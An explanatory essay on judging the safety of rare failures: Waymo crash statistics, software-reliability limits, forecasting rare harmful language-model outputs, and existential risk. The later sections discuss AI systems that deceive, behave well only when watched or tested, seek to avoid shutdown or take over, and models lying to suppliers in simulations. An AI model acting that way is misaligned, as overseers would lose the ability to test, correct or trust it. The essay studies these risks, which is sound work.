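A realistic test has to allow for some deaths. If h is the human death rate and λ is the fleet's true rate, the number of miles that gives the fleet an 80% chance of showing it is safer is roughly

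n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ)]²

As with the statistical power of a medical trial, the gap between the rates is squared, so small improvements take enormous distances to show. For a death rate 20% below the human one, the answer is about 11 billion miles. For a rate 5% below, it is 215 billion. More common outcomes need far less driving:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with none, to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
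|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A large improvement is much easier to show. The formula is unreliable when only a few deaths are expected, so this case needs an exact calculation. If a fleet's death rate were 80% lower, 580 million miles of driving would give about an 87% chance of showing that the fleet is safer.

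The fatality rate for human drivers also changes. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 in 2022. At the 2022 rate, 224 million miles without a death would be enough to show that driverless cars were no worse.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale. The rest of the evidence has to come from letting the cars carry the public. The most dangerous systems would be detected soonest, which makes this less reckless. A fleet with ten times the human death rate would average one death every 9 million miles, so a small trial would probably expose it. But a fleet only slightly worse than human drivers could operate for many years before anyone knew.

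### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

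| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These reductions depend on how Waymo builds the human baseline. It starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven little. It also gives more weight to the areas its taxis visit most, which matters because crash rates vary widely by location. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

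Many people don't report their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

The unit of counting could distort the comparison more. Suppose two cars drive 100 miles each and then collide. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashes after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but it looks twice as dangerous if its record is compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes for both driverless and human-driven cars.

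The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 72. The reduction in rear-end crashes was only 48%, with 88 instead of 169. This may be because a careful car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, though the totals don't show who hit whom. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report driverless crashes. Its results also suggest fewer intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but a mix of types can't show how often the cars crash overall.

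Waymo's percentages imply 3 serious-injury crashes, against 58 for human drivers. That gap is too large to be explained by luck, even with a count as small as 3. An exact 95% confidence interval puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%, if the baseline is right.

Results for single cities are much less certain. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over its miles in Atlanta, while its own cars had none. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same record. By June, Waymo was listing a 100% reduction in serious crashes for three cities, and the rule of three shows how different the evidence behind them is:

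| City | Million miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Upper limit on Waymo's rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 158% |

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a significant comparison. At the 2022 national rate, human drivers would have had between three and four deaths over the same 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 83% of the human rate. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor comparison for city taxis.

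Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million, it would take about 53 years to cover the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% reduction in deaths. If the true reduction is closer to 80%, Waymo could have enough miles by the end of 2027.

### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, very close to Waymo's own figure. Crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police were 68% lower overall. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher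 than the human one.

The 68% depends partly on expert judgment. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. IIHS researchers therefore read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them.

IIHS mainly criticizes the federal reporting system. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate its rivals' crash rates. A company with a poor record has little reason to disclose its mileage. David Harkey, the institute's president, says the system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

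The safety comparison also depends on which human drivers are in the baseline, which here includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for people in the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap. But some people in the newest cars are bad drivers too, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver is strong, but it doesn't establish that they are safer than the best drivers.

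### When the software changes

Waymo pools all its driverless miles, although it has changed the cars' software and hardware many times. It argues that splitting the record would leave too little data in each part, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. The pooled figure is a fair measure of how safe the service has been, but it shows how safe the current version is only if new versions are at least as safe as old ones.

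Suppose Waymo uses a version for three months and it covers 52 million miles. If that version doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would see about 70 instead of 35, which would be hard to miss. But 52 million miles without a death would show only that the version's death rate was below 5.8 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in 2013.

Individual incidents can reveal a fault well before it affects the averages. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo recalled the cars in June after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Repairing such a fault should make the cars safer, but the existing safety record then comes from slightly different cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that a repair can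 introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make a program. The only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Waymo relies on a separate set of checks before each release, so confidence in a new version depends on those checks as well as on the miles driven.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades earlier. A common requirement for critical airliner systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for a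 failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to about 114 years.

Programmers normally repair faults as they find them, so one way to estimate a program's future reliability is to extrapolate from its improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose chance of failing on each input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The waits grow because programmers remove the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

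Testing faster than real time helps only when a system normally receives inputs slowly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to wait about 16 months for a failure at the aircraft standard. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than real time.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the question by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

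t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure therefore has an even chance of running as long again without one. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million is about 0.1%. A developer's good record provides only limited reassurance. If all ten of its previous systems met the standard, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, which leaves too much risk for a system that carries passengers.

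Both papers argue that nobody can demonstrate the safety of such software by testing it before use, not that the software must be unsafe. The same applies to an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still held this view nearly two decades later. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation and the program that checked the answers were correct. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing could show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

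One practical response is to rely less on the software. In their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that must be safer than that needs separate protection that still works when the software fails.

### Counting lesser accidents

Researchers can draw stronger conclusions from limited experience if they make more assumptions. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) responded to RAND's figures by suggesting that testers count crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. Bishop said about a million miles would be enough to show a crash rate no worse than that of human drivers. Thomas (2016), in a reply with the same title, added that the cars would have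 to encounter the same conditions as human drivers, and just as often.

Even then, a crash count predicts deaths only if crashes turn fatal equally often for the AI and for human drivers. Waymo's figures allow a rough test using serious injuries instead of deaths. Among human drivers, 58 of about 1,024 injury crashes were serious, or 5.7%. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 or so injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. The method predicted too many serious crashes for Waymo, but it would predict too few for a system that crashed rarely and at high speed.

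Near misses, such as emergency braking or passing within inches of a cyclist, are more common than crashes and so provide evidence sooner. But they are a less direct measure of deaths than crashes are, and like other surrogates, they can mislead about a new kind of system. For example, a computer that reacts faster than people might safely pass much closer to a cyclist than a human driver could.

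### Starting from earlier evidence

Bayesian methods combine a new record with what people had reason to believe beforehand. In the version that Littlewood and Strigini use, a prior belief works like an imaginary record of a failures in b miles. After x real failures in t miles, the estimated rate is

(a + x) / (b + t)

Suppose a sceptic's prior belief about a driverless fleet carries as much weight as having seen one death in 50 million miles, and an enthusiast's as much as having seen one in a billion. After 100 million real miles without a death, the sceptic would estimate 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles and the enthusiast 0.09, a sevenfold difference. After 10 billion miles and 50 deaths, their estimates would be 0.51 and 0.46.

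The method is useful when the prior belief comes from solid evidence, such as the record of a very similar car. When failures are extremely rare, though, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini found that people who test a program for only a thousand hours can be confident it will last a million only if they essentially believed so before the test began.

### Simulated crashes

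Simulation lets researchers put a system into dangerous situations without endangering anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and ran its software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

This is useful evidence about deaths, because driverless cars have still driven few real miles relative to how rare deaths are. It depends on the simulated cars and people behaving like real ones, including when they react to a move the original driver never made. It also covers only crashes that human drivers have had, so it would miss any new kinds of fatal crash that driverless cars might cause.

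### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because people send them billions of queries a day. If testers try 1,000 queries and get no harmful answers, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3 million harmful answers per billion queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each query by estimating the probability that it produces harmful output, even if the model has never actually produced any. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as they try more queries. For each probability p they calculate a score

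ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many kinds of distribution, extreme value theory predicts that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Extending the line then gives about 4.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

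They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution. A forecast that can be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is much better than assuming the risk is zero because a test found no failures.

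Estimating the probability of a rare failure can take thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. It responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, and at least once to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. For example, if the altered model answers harmfully 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write those same answers, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it works only if the altered model makes the same kinds of mistake as the original. It also relies on an AI judge to recognise harm, and the judge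 may miss harmful answers that are too sophisticated for it.

Extrapolation also assumes that the pattern continues beyond the tested range and that future queries resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, far short of the billions that a popular model receives. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude. People who want dangerous answers will keep changing their questions until one works, so the worst query a model receives may be unlike anything in the test.

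## Catastrophic and irreversible outcomes

When a driverless car crashes or a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, the developer can study the failure and correct the system before it fails again. Some failures would leave nobody able to do this, and they are the hardest cases for the premise that mistakes are survivable.

### Rare, catastrophic and irreversible

A *rare* harm seldom happens, a *catastrophic* one hurts very many people at once, and an *irreversible* one causes a loss nobody can restore. Whether a loss is irreversible depends on whose loss it is. If a government builds a dam that floods a valley, the families there lose their homes for good, but the country survives. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. It calls a risk *existential* only if it could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently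 and drastically reduce its potential.

| Harm | Rare | Catastrophic | Irreversible | What results can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant leaks medical records | No | No | Yes | How often it happens, within months |
| A driverless car kills a pedestrian | Yes | No | Yes, for the victim | How often it happens, after hundreds of millions of miles |
| An AI error cuts off a country's electricity for a day | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | What went wrong, in time to prevent a repeat |
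| An AI system helps someone release a virus that kills most of humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little until it is too late |
| People gradually forget how to run essential services without AI | No | Possibly | Possibly | Early signs, if anyone looks for them |

### Why nobody can score these outcomes afterwards

A disaster like the virus can be scored only after the harm is done. Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks because there is no opportunity to learn from the errors, so people have to foresee the danger and pay for precautions in advance. Smaller losses can also be irreversible. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, which the line did not cover, and France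 learned where its defences were weak too late to avoid defeat.

A single event also isn't enough to estimate a rate. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand would have expected the world to survive 99.9% of such tests, so its survival was almost no evidence against that estimate. Physicists know from their calculations, rather than from the test's result, that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people have to make decisions based on what they know at the time.

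A long record without a disaster seems more reassuring. But a safe system would have a clean record, and so might a dangerous one that has never had the opportunity to do serious harm. Bayes' rule shows how much the record should change people's minds:

P(unsafe | clean record) = P(clean record | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(clean record)

Suppose people start with a 10% belief that a system is unsafe. A safe system is certain to have a clean record. If an unsafe one would have caused a disaster by now with probability h, the rule becomes

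P(unsafe | clean record) = 0.1 × (1 − h) / [0.1 × (1 − h) + 0.9]

| Chance that an unsafe system would have caused a disaster by now (h) | Chance that the system is unsafe, given a clean record |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 9.9% |
| 0% | 10% |

If there is a 10% chance that a system is unsafe, and an unsafe system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, it would take about 239 years without a disaster to lower the 10% to 1%. If the system never has an opportunity to cause a disaster, no length of time is enough. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom warn that records are even less informative about disasters that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to find a record of one.

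An AI system may get the opportunity to cause a catastrophe only when people give it more power, and its behaviour may then change. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who divides his kingdom between the two daughters who flatter him and discovers their contempt only once they are in charge. An AI system with the goal of avoiding shutdown would have a reason to behave well while people could still shut it down. Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed some engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Investigators could test the cars on real roads, but the equivalent test for an AI system would mean giving it a real opportunity to overpower humanity, which nobody should do.

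### First critical tries

These arguments show that a good record can't rule out such a disaster, but they don't show that one is likely. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives the example of sipping from a bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker could not learn from the mistake, but this is no reason to worry because poison is so unlikely. People disagree widely about how likely a disaster from advanced AI is.

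By a "first critical try", Carlsmith mainly means the first time that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people's survival would depend on what the systems chose to do. This could happen in several ways:

- One AI system could become powerful enough to take over alone. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this by keeping power spread widely enough, and should try to.
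- A group of systems could become able to take over by working together. This is harder to prevent, because people may need some AI agents to keep others in check.
- Many systems could each seek power without any agreement between them. If they did so six months apart, people might have time to deal with each one. If they did so within days, people might not recover.

People can still learn from smaller failures before any of these points, for example by catching a weaker system trying to take over. Carlsmith also observes that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, after practising in similar situations with lower stakes.

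Yudkowsky's counterexample is Mars Observer, a NASA probe that lost contact with Earth in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA had experience from earlier probes and knew the physics thoroughly. Fuel and oxidiser vapour had probably leaked over eleven months in zero gravity and then exploded. Tests on Earth could not have reproduced those conditions exactly. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky denies that people can learn something from weaker systems. As commenters on *Irretrievability* point out, the question is whether they can learn enough, and a few spacecraft examples can't settle that.

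### Smaller disasters, staged release and gradual harm

Many disasters have smaller precursors. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, though he sees no such precedent for most serious existential risks. Precursors help if they have the same causes as the large disaster and people notice them in time. It is reasonable to assume this for meteors, but an AI system that is better at deception may leave fewer failures for people to notice.

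However, AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods, argues Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher quoted by a commenter on *Irretrievability*. In 2022 Karnofsky thought AI systems were still too weak for researchers to study this properly, and compared the work to studying human medicine using only lab mice. That has changed. The models in Andon Labs' simulated shops lie to suppliers, and according to Wiblin, who later interviewed him, Karnofsky thinks safety research used to be frustrating and short of feedback but now offers plenty of concrete work. The King Lear problem remains, though, because nobody has studied a system that could overpower humanity.

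Developers can also release a system in stages. Suppose a fault causes a serious accident for one user in 100,000. If the developer releases the system to 300,000 people first, there is a 95% chance of at least one accident, and the expected number is three. Staged release is clearly better for this kind of fault, because releasing the system to 100 million people at once would cause about 1,000 accidents.

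Staged release works less well when the danger comes from scale. Suppose the system controls household batteries, and every copy responds to a price change by charging at the same moment. An electricity grid could cope with 300,000 homes doing this but might collapse with 100 million. Staged release requires that the results of each stage arrive before the next begins, that the system behave in much the same way in both stages, and that people be able to withdraw it. A company under pressure from rivals may not wait for slow results, and withdrawal becomes difficult once hospitals or banks depend on the system.

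Other harms build up gradually, which gives people time to respond. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) says there is some truth in the view that safety will "take care of itself", because people will spend more on it as they use AI for more important work. But it warns that markets and safety research take time to adjust, and AI may progress faster than either. People also have to recognise a gradual change as harmful while they can still reverse it. Bostrom's list of existential risks includes "whimpers", in which a civilisation slowly but irrevocably loses the things people value. Such a loss might have no particular date on which anyone could record a failure.

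### Laws that require incident reports

Smaller failures are useful evidence only if somebody reports them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

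How much these laws reveal depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53 has four categories:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
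- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Only the last of these clearly covers a failure that has not yet hurt anyone. A developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident if nobody is injured. Aviation authorities collect much earlier warnings, and NASA has gathered confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others since 1976. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from incident reports unless developers also disclose how much people use each model, just as nobody can calculate a crash rate per mile without mileage. The laws are more likely to reveal new kinds of failure than to show how common those failures are.

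### The school in Minab

People may disagree about AI's role in a disaster even when everyone can see the disaster itself. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. US forces were choosing targets with the help of Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

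Middle East Eye cites a New York Times report that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

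In the main official finding so far, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime (The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). This finding concerns American responsibility and does not settle how much the AI contributed. The Pentagon's own review reportedly attributes the strike to old intelligence, cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the review's findings in July, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

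All these accounts could be true, because they describe different steps in choosing a target. Officers with the same old data and no AI might have made the same mistake. In 1988, without any AI, the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But the speed of AI targeting may have left people too little time to notice that the building was a school. To tell how much the AI mattered, investigators would need to know what each person saw, how long they had to check it and what they would have done without Maven. Amnesty International UK has called for an investigation that examines any use of AI at each step and publishes its results. Without such an investigation, the deaths give the public very little evidence about how reliable Maven is.

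### Judging a system before the event

Evaluators have to judge a system beforehand when they cannot wait for the outcome. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would not cause one even though it could, or trustworthy AI advisers say it is safe.

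Carlsmith expects near-term safety cases to rest heavily on what a system cannot do. But showing that a system lacks an ability requires an upper limit on what it can do, and Mahran's proof suggests why passing a test may establish only a lower limit. Arguing that a system would not cause a catastrophe requires understanding its motives. Relying on AI advisers brings back the problem of an adviser whose reasoning nobody can follow.

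A good record can also make reviewers careless. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Stress tests can give better evidence than waiting, because testers can create situations in which an unsafe system would probably fail. In the Bayes example, passing a test that 90% of unsafe systems would fail lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 10% to 1.1%. But if an unsafe system can recognise 95% of such tests and behaves well in them, passing one lowers the chance only to 9.6%. Testers who are less capable than the system may not know how often it recognises them.

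The test also has to be safe. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test whose designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused a still-disputed number of deaths. Experts had been right in 1945 that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they badly underestimated the size of this explosion.

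Limiting what an AI system can do reduces how much people have to judge. If the system runs a chemical plant but cannot override a mechanical safety valve, an inspector can check the valve without understanding the AI. The government could build a low dam that floods only empty fields, and decide later whether to raise it. Such limits also reduce the benefit, and the loss grows as the system becomes more capable. They may also become harder for people to enforce. Carlsmith expects that defending against a superintelligent hacker, or supervising an assistant whose behaviour nobody understands, may take another superintelligent AI. People would then have to decide whether to trust the AI that enforces the limits, and they might be no better at judging its work than that of the system it supervises.
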